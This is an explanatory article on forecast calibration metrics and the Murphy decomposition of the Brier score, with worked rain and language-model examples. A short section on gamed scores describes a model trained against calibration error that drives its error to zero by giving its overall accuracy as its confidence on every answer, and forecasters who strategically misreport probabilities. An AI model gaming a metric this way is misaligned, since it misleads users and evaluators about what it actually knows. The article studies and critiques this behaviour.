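# How calibration metrics can be gamed, and why resolution matters as much as reliability

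## What does it mean for a forecast to be calibrated, and how is the error computed?

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70% of the days when a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that level. Meteorologists and statisticians have studied calibration for decades. Researchers now apply the concept to any person or system that quantifies its uncertainty, such as human forecasters, image classifiers, and language models that state their confidence in an answer.

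A calibration metric turns this agreement into a single number. Such metrics are easy to compute and read, but a forecaster can score almost perfectly on several of them without being able to tell one case from another. Meteorologists call the ability to tell cases apart resolution, and it matters just as much as calibration to anyone who has to act on the forecast.

### Forecasts, outcomes and the base rate

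Take a service that issues a chance of rain each morning. The forecast, f, is the stated probability, a number between 0 and 1. The outcome, y, is 1 if rain falls and 0 if the day stays dry. The base rate is the share of all scored days on which rain fell. The service is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that it uses,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid f = p) = p.$$

Rain forecasts are calibrated if it rains after a tenth of the 10% forecasts, nine tenths of the 90% forecasts, and so on. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since even calibrated 70% forecasts are followed by a dry day three times in ten.

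Calibration must hold at each probability level, which is stricter than getting the average right. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service and two private companies against records from 734 stations, covering November 2008 to October 2010. In the warm season, the Weather Service's three-day-ahead forecasts averaged 15.8%, while rain fell 21.9% of the time. That shortfall is a calibration failure, but the service could have corrected the average by raising a few forecasts much too far and still have been wrong at every level.

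### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

To check calibration at all probability levels at once, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, and computes the mean forecast and the observed frequency of the event in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the mean forecast. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the stated probabilities were too high, and a point above it means they were too low.

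Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from that diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it. For N forecasts in M bins, where bin m holds n_m forecasts with mean forecast f̄_m and observed frequency ȳ_m,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{f}_m\bigr|.$$

Here is the calculation for ten invented days, four of them wet, with five bins of equal width.

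| Bin | Forecasts and outcomes | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of days | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.05 dry, 0.10 dry, 0.10 dry, 0.15 rain | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.30 dry, 0.30 dry | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.4–0.6 | none | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.70 rain, 0.70 dry | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.90 rain, 0.90 rain | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

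The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.18. On average, the stated chance of rain was 18 percentage points away from the observed frequency in its bin.

Ten days are far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Two forecasts of 70% can only produce an observed frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1, so there will be a gap however good the forecaster is. To deal with this, Bickel and colleagues left out any probability that a provider had used fewer than 40 times and drew a band around the diagonal to allow for chance. By their formula, 40 forecasts of 50% count as calibrated if the observed frequency is within about 20 percentage points of 50%. Most of the Weather Service's warm-season probabilities still fell outside the band, which was narrow because the sample was so large.

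ECE has several variants. Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more; for the ten days it is 0.19. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.30. Some researchers also choose the bins so that each holds the same number of forecasts. All of these methods compare group averages, so they don't measure how close an individual forecast was to its own outcome.

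### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does look at individual forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2.$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The ten days score 0.1525, and nearly half of that comes from the one wet day with a 15% forecast, which contributes (0.15 − 1)², or about 0.72, to the total of 1.525 before dividing by ten.

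Log loss takes the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened and averages its negative logarithm:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln f_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-f_i)\bigr].$$

For the ten days it is 0.46. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, but ECE is not proper. Neither proper score measures calibration alone, though. A forecaster who says 50% before each toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and still gets a Brier score of 0.25.

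AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random case where the event happened received a higher forecast than a random case where it did not, with ties counting half. The ten days contain 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a wet day and a dry day. The wet day had the higher forecast in 20 of them and tied in one, so AUROC is 20.5/24, or 0.85. Random forecasts would score 0.5 on average. The user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, reports that forecasts of unusually cool weather in Europe in the summer of 2019 had an AUROC of 0.859 for days 5 to 11 and 0.593 for days 19 to 32.

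Only the order of the forecasts affects AUROC. If the service in the table had halved every forecast, its AUROC would still be 0.85, even though its average forecast chance of rain would have fallen to 21% when it rained on 40% of the ten days. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide for meteorologists, treats AUROC as a measure of potential usefulness, because a biased forecast can still score well and recalibration may then correct the bias.

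### When the event is "my answer is correct"

The same tools work for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, once its output is written as a forecast and an outcome. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses what is now the standard method. The forecast is the probability the network gives its top class, and the outcome is 1 if that class is right and 0 otherwise. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads. One picture of a dog gets 0.92 for toad and 0.04 each for cat and dog, so it enters the calculation as f = 0.92 and y = 0. With five bins, the nine pictures give an ECE of 0.104.

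This conversion discards the probabilities of every class except the top one. Pavlovic describes two models that predict with equal confidence that an image contains no creature, but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". Their ECE is identical, even though a self-driving car might well need to treat the two outputs differently.

A more accurate model can also be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of images. The larger network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

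With language models, it is also necessary to identify the forecast. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three possible sources: the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text, the confidence it states in words, and behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer. These need not agree. A model can have well-calibrated internal probabilities but poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse, and most users see only the statements.

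Verbalized confidence is a probability of being correct that the model states in its output. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence this way. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with GPT-3's own answers, and labeled each answer with the model's accuracy on that type of problem. They admit the method is crude, since an easy product like 10 × 10 would get a low label if most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

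They then tested the model on unfamiliar kinds of problem and compared it with a constant forecaster, which gives every case the same probability. On questions with several correct answers, the trained model had the better Brier score, 0.220 against 0.341. On multiplication and division, the Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.155 and 0.153, but the constant forecaster had less than half the binned calibration error, 0.085 against 0.190. The constant forecaster had learned nothing about individual questions, but it did well because the model's overall accuracy had changed little between the training problems and these.

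When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy, so two models that answer the same questions face different forecasting tasks, which makes rankings harder to interpret. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores stated confidence by the Brier score, names Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model, with a score of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right. Calling Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated slightly overstates the result, because a low Brier score can come from good calibration, from telling right answers from wrong ones, or from high accuracy, which leaves little uncertainty.

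A single bin is easier to interpret. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports how often models were right when they gave a confidence of 90 to 100%. In the "clean" condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 such answers with a mean confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 with a mean confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% were right. Fable's confidence matched its accuracy less closely in the "buried" condition, with a mean confidence of 93.5% and 88.9% of answers right.

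### Who relies on these numbers

Weather services have the longest practice in scoring forecasts. By 1988 the Brier score was one of the most widely used scores for rain probabilities, and the National Weather Service used a slightly modified version, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988). Its parent agency, NOAA, has published Brier scores for rain forecasts four to seven days ahead. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, explains its diagrams to the public in *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*.

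Forecasting tournaments use similar scores to rank people and, increasingly, AI systems. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest on questions about real events, uses a version of the Brier score that adjusts for question difficulty. On its scale, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026, the organizers found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

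Model evaluations report calibration inconsistently. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level questions, collects a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer and reports root-mean-square calibration error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) does the same for 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science. But Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models by accuracy, with calibration error as extra information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in any of the developers' own reports for nine recent model families.

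More reporting would be welcome, but it would also make the reported numbers matter more. Once a number determines who wins a prize or which version of a model is kept during training, improving it becomes a goal in itself. Sempere and Lawsen described this problem for human forecasters in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). For example, if a platform scores people relative to one another, a forecaster could improve their own standing by posting bad forecasts from puppet accounts, which would also make the platform's combined forecast worse.

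### Three routes to a gamed score

Calibration metrics can be gamed unintentionally. If a model is trained to reduce calibration error, the optimizer, meaning any procedure that adjusts a model to improve a score, favors whatever change lowers that error, and the easiest change may not make the model's forecasts more informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

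An evaluator can also make the error look smaller by changing the metric's settings, without changing the forecasts. If all ten days in the rain example go into a single bin, the mean forecast is 0.42 against a base rate of 0.40, so ECE falls from 0.18 to 0.02. This can happen without any dishonesty, when someone tries several settings and reports the one that looks cleanest. *TCSAlgBench* states which code and settings produced its figures, so a reader can at least check them.

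Finally, a forecaster can deliberately misreport its probabilities to get a better score. ECE can reward this even when the forecaster knows the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a case in which always saying 50% scores better than reporting honestly, and *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives one in which a strategic forecaster reduces the error to exactly zero. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) describes such measures as "rewarding strategic distortion".

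Prize rules can create the same incentive. Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, which paid only the top few places, encouraged people to report probabilities they didn't believe. Exaggerated forecasts score worse on average, but they are more likely to earn the exceptionally good score needed to win money.

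## How does the Murphy decomposition separate reliability from resolution?

A Brier score depends on how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, on how well the forecaster tells one case from another, and on how predictable the events were to begin with. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, found a way to measure the three separately:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

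Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is subtracted, so more of it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so forecasters can't change it.

Suppose rain falls on 30 of 100 days. A forecaster says 0.8 on 20 days, and 14 of those turn out wet. On the other 80 days the forecaster says 0.2, and 16 turn out wet. The observed frequency of rain is therefore 0.7 after a forecast of 0.8, and 0.2 after a forecast of 0.2. The 0.8 forecasts are too high by 0.1 and make up one fifth of the total, so ECE is 0.02.

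### Sanders's two terms

The derivation starts by sorting the days into groups, one for each probability that the forecaster uses. Group k has n_k days, all with the same forecast f_k, and a share ȳ_k of them are wet. The error on any one day is the sum of two gaps:

$$f_k - y = (f_k - \bar{y}_k) + (\bar{y}_k - y).$$

The first gap is the same for every day in the group. The second is the difference between the group's frequency, ȳ_k, and that day's outcome. Squaring their sum gives the square of each gap plus twice their product. Because the outcomes in the group average ȳ_k, the second gap averages zero, and so does the product.

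That leaves the squared first gap and the average of the squared second gap, which is the variance of the outcomes within the group. A share ȳ_k of the days are wet and contribute (1 − ȳ_k)² each, while the dry days contribute ȳ_k² each, and the average simplifies to ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k). Weighting each group by its share of the N days gives

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

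The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published this split in 1963. According to *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a review of such methods, it was apparently the first of its kind. In the rain example, reliability is 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002, and refinement is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.170. Their sum is 0.172, the same Brier score that the original formula gives.

Refinement is the score that would remain after correcting every label to match the observed frequency in its group. It is zero only if every group is entirely wet or entirely dry, and the labels' numerical values don't affect it. Yates gives the deliberately absurd example of a market analyst who gets a refinement of zero, the best possible score, by using only even tenths (0, 0.2 and so on) on days when the Dow Jones rises and only odd tenths on other days.

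Yates reports that Sanders called this term "resolution", while *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) calls it "sharpness", a word that now usually means something else.

### Murphy's third term

Refinement still depends partly on the climate. Even if the forecasters are equally skilled, groups of days are likely to have a more even mix of rainy and dry days in a town where it rains half the time than in a desert. Murphy's version accounts for this by comparing refinement with the uncertainty term, which is the variance of all the outcomes together, ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate.

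By the law of total variance, the overall variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate:

$$\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) = \text{refinement} + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2.$$

This holds because the weighted average of the group frequencies is ȳ. The sum on the right is therefore the weighted average of ȳ_k² minus ȳ², and refinement is ȳ minus the weighted average of ȳ_k². Adding the two cancels the average of ȳ_k² and leaves ȳ − ȳ².

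The sum on the right is resolution. Refinement is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, and substituting that into Sanders's formula gives Murphy's:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

For the hundred days, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.032 + 0.008 = 0.040. The Brier score is 0.002 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.172, as before.

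A constant forecaster who says 0.3 every day has only one group, and its frequency equals both the forecast and the base rate, so reliability and resolution are both zero. This forecaster has a better ECE than the first (0 versus 0.02) but a worse Brier score (0.21 versus 0.172), because ECE has no counterpart to resolution. The first forecaster's slightly wrong label adds 0.002 to the Brier score, while separating the wetter days from the drier ones reduces it by 0.040.

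*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, which means it has a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate.

### What changes each term

Subtracting uncertainty from the Brier score can reverse a comparison between forecasters who faced different cases. Yates describes two diagnosticians, A with a Brier score of 0.13 and B with a worse score of 0.23. 10% of A's patients had the disease and 45% of B's did, so uncertainty was 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. A scored 0.04 worse than someone who gave every patient the base rate would have, and B scored 0.0175 better.

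Resolution depends on how the forecaster groups the cases. Yates points out that one could compute it even if the forecasts weren't numbers. If the rain forecaster had said "umbrella" on the 20 days and "no umbrella" on the other 80, resolution would still be 0.040.

Resolution would also be 0.040 if the forecaster had mixed up the labels, saying 0.2 on the 20 wetter days and 0.8 on the 80 drier ones. Reliability would be much worse, at 0.338, and the Brier score would be 0.508. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, a classifier that always predicts the opposite of what happens. It has the highest possible resolution and a reliability term of 1. Forecasts with high resolution contain information, but their stated probabilities can still be wrong. Unlike resolution, AUROC depends on the direction of the forecasts. It is 0.69 for the original rain forecasts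 and 0.31 for the reversed ones.

Researchers disagree about whether reliability and resolution are independent. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert say they are, and add that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Yates says they aren't, because both terms contain the same group frequencies. Much depends on what changes, since giving each group a new label of its own affects only reliability, but moving days from one group to another usually affects both.

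For example, suppose the rain forecaster gets better at spotting rain and moves ten wet days from the 0.2 group to the 0.8 group. Now 24 of the 30 days with a forecast of 0.8 are wet, which matches the forecast exactly, but only 6 of the 70 days with a forecast of 0.2 are. Resolution rises from 0.040 to 0.107, and the Brier score improves from 0.172 to 0.112. But ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.08, because a forecast of 0.2 is now too high for the days left in that group.

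In practice, the two terms often behave differently. Yates cites Sanders's finding, based on years of weather forecasts, that miscalibration accounted for much less of the Brier score than refinement did. Forecasts four days ahead were worse than forecasts one day ahead largely because they had less resolution. Yates also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people feedback on both terms as they answered factual questions. Reliability generally improved, but resolution hardly changed. Yates notes that the participants apparently got little or no explanation of what their resolution scores meant, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that resolution is harder to teach.

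The same gap appears with language models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence a model stated with the confidence implied by its behavior and by its internal activity. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to separate statistically, but the behavioral signal had more than twice the resolution of the stated confidence. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.

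### Sharpness is not resolution

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are near 0 and 1. Measuring it doesn't require knowing any outcomes, so it is easy to fake and easy to mistake for knowledge.

Suppose the rain forecaster keeps the same two groups of days but says 0.99 instead of 0.8 and 0.01 instead of 0.2. The forecasts are much sharper. Resolution stays at 0.040, since the groups haven't changed, but reliability rises to 0.2 × 0.29² + 0.8 × 0.19² = 0.0457. The Brier score is now 0.2157, slightly worse than saying 0.3 every day. All the versions of the hundred-day forecast have an uncertainty of 0.21:

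| Forecasts | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.172 |
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.0457 | 0.040 | 0.2157 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (reversed) | 0.58 | 0.338 | 0.040 | 0.508 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 (corrected) | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |

Sharpness is still valuable when forecasts are calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. They were writing about forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as wind speed, where a narrower distribution is sharper.

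They motivated the principle with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and gave the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster didn't know μ and always gave the same wider distribution, with variance 2. Two others knew μ but added errors to their forecasts.

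Gneiting and colleagues then ran a standard calibration check, which looks at where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. All four forecasters passed or very nearly passed. The check couldn't distinguish the expert from the forecaster who knew nothing about the current round, though the expert's forecasts were clearly sharper.

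The principle works for yes-or-no events because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities equal the group frequencies, so the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution. If the rain forecaster corrects 0.8 to 0.7, the variance of the forecasts falls from 0.058 to 0.040, because the correction removes the part that came from false confidence.

Gneiting and colleagues stated their principle as a deliberately loose conjecture. According to Pohle's *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), Alexander Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for forecasts that are calibrated at every value they take. Pohle objects that real forecasts are seldom calibrated this way, and that using more information can mean accepting some miscalibration.

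Pohle's example uses the same simulated setup. One forecaster ignores μ and always predicts an average of 0, which is calibrated and has a mean squared error of 2. Another sees μ with random noise and uses that noisy value as the forecast, which is miscalibrated and has a mean squared error of 1 plus the variance of the noise. The miscalibrated forecaster does better when the noise variance is 0.5, with an error of 1.5, but worse when it is 2, with an error of 3. A rule that only considers calibrated forecasts would pick the uninformed forecaster both times. Pohle therefore proposes minimizing miscalibration and maximizing resolution jointly, which amounts to optimizing the expected score.

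### A shorter derivation, and other scores

Murphy's own proof was long and partly geometric. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same outcomes. The first set, p, is the original forecasts. The second, q, replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. The third, r, is a reference forecast, normally the base rate every time. If B is the Brier score, then

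$$B(p) = [B(p) - B(q)] - [B(r) - B(q)] + B(r).$$

This holds because B(q) and B(r) cancel. Siegert then shows algebraically that the first bracket is Murphy's reliability, the second is resolution and B(r) is uncertainty. For the rain forecaster, B(p) is 0.172, B(q) is 0.170 and B(r) is 0.210, so reliability is 0.172 − 0.170 = 0.002 and resolution is 0.210 − 0.170 = 0.040. Reliability is thus how much the score would improve if the labels were corrected in hindsight, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the reference.

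The equation holds for any score and any reference, so the resolution it gives depends on the reference chosen. Siegert decomposed forecasts of average European summer temperatures for 27 years, using a counterpart of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when compared with the historical distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 when compared with a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature. The second figure was lower because the simple forecast already captured some of the warming trend.

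An arbitrary score wouldn't necessarily give meaningful terms, however. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score does, extending a result that Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had published for yes-or-no events in 1982. The argument needs two quantities. The entropy e(q) is the expected score from forecasting q when q is the true probability. The divergence d(p, q) is how much worse the expected score gets from forecasting p when the truth is q. Under a strictly proper score, the divergence is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. With bars for group frequencies as before,

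$$\text{expected score} = e(\bar{y}) - \text{average of } d(\bar{y}, \bar{y}_k) + \text{average of } d(f_k, \bar{y}_k).$$

For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)², which gives Murphy's formula again. For log loss, e(q) is the entropy from information theory and d(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The rain forecaster's log loss splits into uncertainty 0.611, resolution 0.088 and reliability 0.006, for a total of 0.528.

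The choice of score matters more for the forecaster who says 0.99 and 0.01. Under log loss, that forecaster has a reliability of 0.498 and a total of 1.021, while a forecaster who says 0.3 every day has a total of 0.611. Under the Brier score, the two have almost the same total.

Bröcker also gives a reason to treat resolution as a measure of information. Suppose one could statistically reproduce forecaster B's record using only forecaster A's forecasts and some random numbers. Then A knows at least as much as B, and Bröcker proves that A's resolution is at least as high under every strictly proper score. A's total score might still be worse if A is badly calibrated. If neither forecaster's record can be reproduced from the other's forecasts in this way, the ranking may depend on which score one uses.

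### When a bin holds different forecasts

Murphy's formula is exact when every forecast in a group is the same. Many forecasters rarely repeat a probability, so analysts sort the forecasts into bins and use the mean forecast in each. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), worked out what is missing:

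$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} + \mathrm{WBV} - \mathrm{WBC}.$$

The within-bin variance (WBV) is the average squared difference between each forecast and the mean forecast in its bin. The within-bin covariance term (WBC) is twice the average product of the forecast's difference from its bin's mean forecast and the outcome's difference from the event's frequency in that bin. WBC is positive if the higher forecasts within a bin tend to be the ones where the event happened.

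The earlier ten-day rain table, with its five bins, shows the effect. Its reliability of 0.037, minus its resolution of 0.115, plus its uncertainty of 0.24, gives 0.162, but the true Brier score is 0.1525. The difference comes entirely from the lowest bin, which holds forecasts of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15. The one wet day in that bin had the highest forecast, so the forecaster was distinguishing between days within the bin, which the ordinary resolution term doesn't count. Adding the WBV of 0.0005 and subtracting the WBC of 0.010 gives the true score of 0.1525.

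Researchers disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because relabelling the forecasts can't easily remove them. That raises the ten-day resolution from 0.115 to 0.1245. Siegert uses score differences, which include the terms in reliability instead and lower the reliability term from 0.037 to 0.0275. The sum is exact either way, but Siegert's choice makes the same forecasts look about a quarter less miscalibrated. Anyone who publishes a decomposition should therefore state which convention they used.

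The missing terms can be large. Stephenson and colleagues decomposed the Brier score of 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific's surface would be warmer than normal. With very few bins, the three ordinary terms overstated the score by up to 25%.

With ten bins, the discrepancy is usually smaller. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, reports discrepancies of up to about 0.002 for agents that made 350 predictions each. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the discrepancy was 0.003 to 0.006 for confidence that language models stated in words, and no more than about 0.001 for confidence read from their internal states. These discrepancies are small, but some are larger than the rain forecaster's entire reliability term, which was 0.002.

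Another option is to avoid bins altogether. Yates's covariance decomposition uses only averages over the whole set of forecasts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(f) + (\bar{f} - \bar{y})^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, y).$$

The five-term formula reduces to this decomposition if all the forecasts go into a single bin. For the hundred days, it gives 0.21 + 0.0576 + 0.0004 − 0.096 = 0.172. The covariance plays a similar role to resolution, except that it is negative if higher forecasts tend to go with fewer events.

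Yates tried this on 38 people who forecast 20 college basketball games. The person with the best Brier score gave home teams an average chance of winning that was 28 percentage points higher when they won than when they lost. For the person with the worst score, the average was 7.5 points lower when home teams won than when they lost. However, the method doesn't isolate miscalibration at each stated probability, which reliability measures.

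### Why small samples distort the terms

Even with exact groups, the terms are estimates. If the true chance of rain in a group is 0.8, the observed frequency over 20 days will usually differ from 0.8. The reliability term squares the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, so gaps in either direction increase it, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually get a positive reliability term by chance.

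The average size of this effect is easy to work out if the days are independent. The observed frequency in group k varies around its true value π_k with a variance of π_k(1 − π_k)/n_k. Weighting each group by n_k/N cancels n_k, so chance adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

to reliability on average. For a forecaster who uses 0.8 and 0.2 over 100 days and is perfectly calibrated, that comes to (0.16 + 0.16)/100 = 0.0032. The rain forecaster's measured reliability was 0.002, so the hundred days provide no evidence of miscalibration at all.

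The bias grows with the number of groups. If a calibrated forecaster uses ten probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.95, on ten days each, the expected reliability term is about 0.017. Resolution rises by almost as much, because chance also moves the group frequencies away from the base rate. The two errors nearly cancel in the Brier score, so they can't be detected from the score alone.

In the extreme case, every forecast is different, so each group contains only one day. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, and resolution reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty. A hundred different random numbers used as forecasts would therefore appear to have perfect resolution, though their reliability would be terrible.

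For this reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the sample decomposition is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve. Siegert's temperature data show how this happens. Siegert turned the 27 forecasts into probabilities that each summer would be warmer than the last and sorted them into five bins. The top bin held eight forecasts averaging 0.89, and all eight summers were warmer. With only those eight summers as evidence, recalibrating to the observed frequency would raise the forecast probability to 1.

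This correction improved the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.116. A smoother correction, a fitted curve with two parameters, improved it to 0.128. Estimated reliability was 0.022 with the bins and 0.010 with the curve, and estimated resolution was 0.125 with the bins and 0.113 with the curve. Siegert didn't test either correction on new years, so it isn't clear which estimates are closer to the truth, but the curve was less able to fit chance patterns in the data.

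*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains CORP, a more recent method that uses an algorithm to choose the groups. The algorithm merges neighboring forecasts until the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. This prevents an analyst from picking convenient bins, but CORP still fits the correction to the same outcomes used for scoring, so small samples still make both miscalibration and resolution look larger than they are.

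## How can a forecast with no information score well on calibration?

In the hundred-day example, a forecaster who said 0.3 every day had a calibration error of zero. The same thing works for any kind of event. If every forecast equals the base rate π, then seeing the forecast reveals nothing about the case, so

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid f=\pi) = \Pr(y=1) = \pi.$$

That is the definition of calibration, so ECE, root-mean-square error and maximum calibration error are all zero too.

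This result describes the whole population that cases are drawn from, not a particular sample. A real forecaster has to estimate π from past cases, and the frequency in the next batch won't match it exactly, but the difference is usually small. With a base rate of 0.3 and 1,000 new independent cases, the observed frequency will typically be within a percentage point or two of 30%.

Among calibrated forecasters, the constant one has the worst expected Brier score, because it has no resolution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves the same for a family of losses that includes log loss. ECE gives the constant forecaster the same score as the calibrated forecaster with the best expected Brier score.

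Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show this in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had its own chance of getting a right answer, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then compared four ways of assigning confidence to the answers:

| Confidence in each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
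| The question's chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with 1 likelier on easier questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Always saying 0.5 gets the same ECE as knowing every outcome. The last method contains some information despite its poor scores, since two thirds of the answers with a confidence of 1 are right, compared with one third of those with a confidence of 0. Changing these confidences to 2/3 and 1/3 would lower its Brier score to 0.22, which is better than the score for always saying 0.5.

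### Same answers, constant confidence

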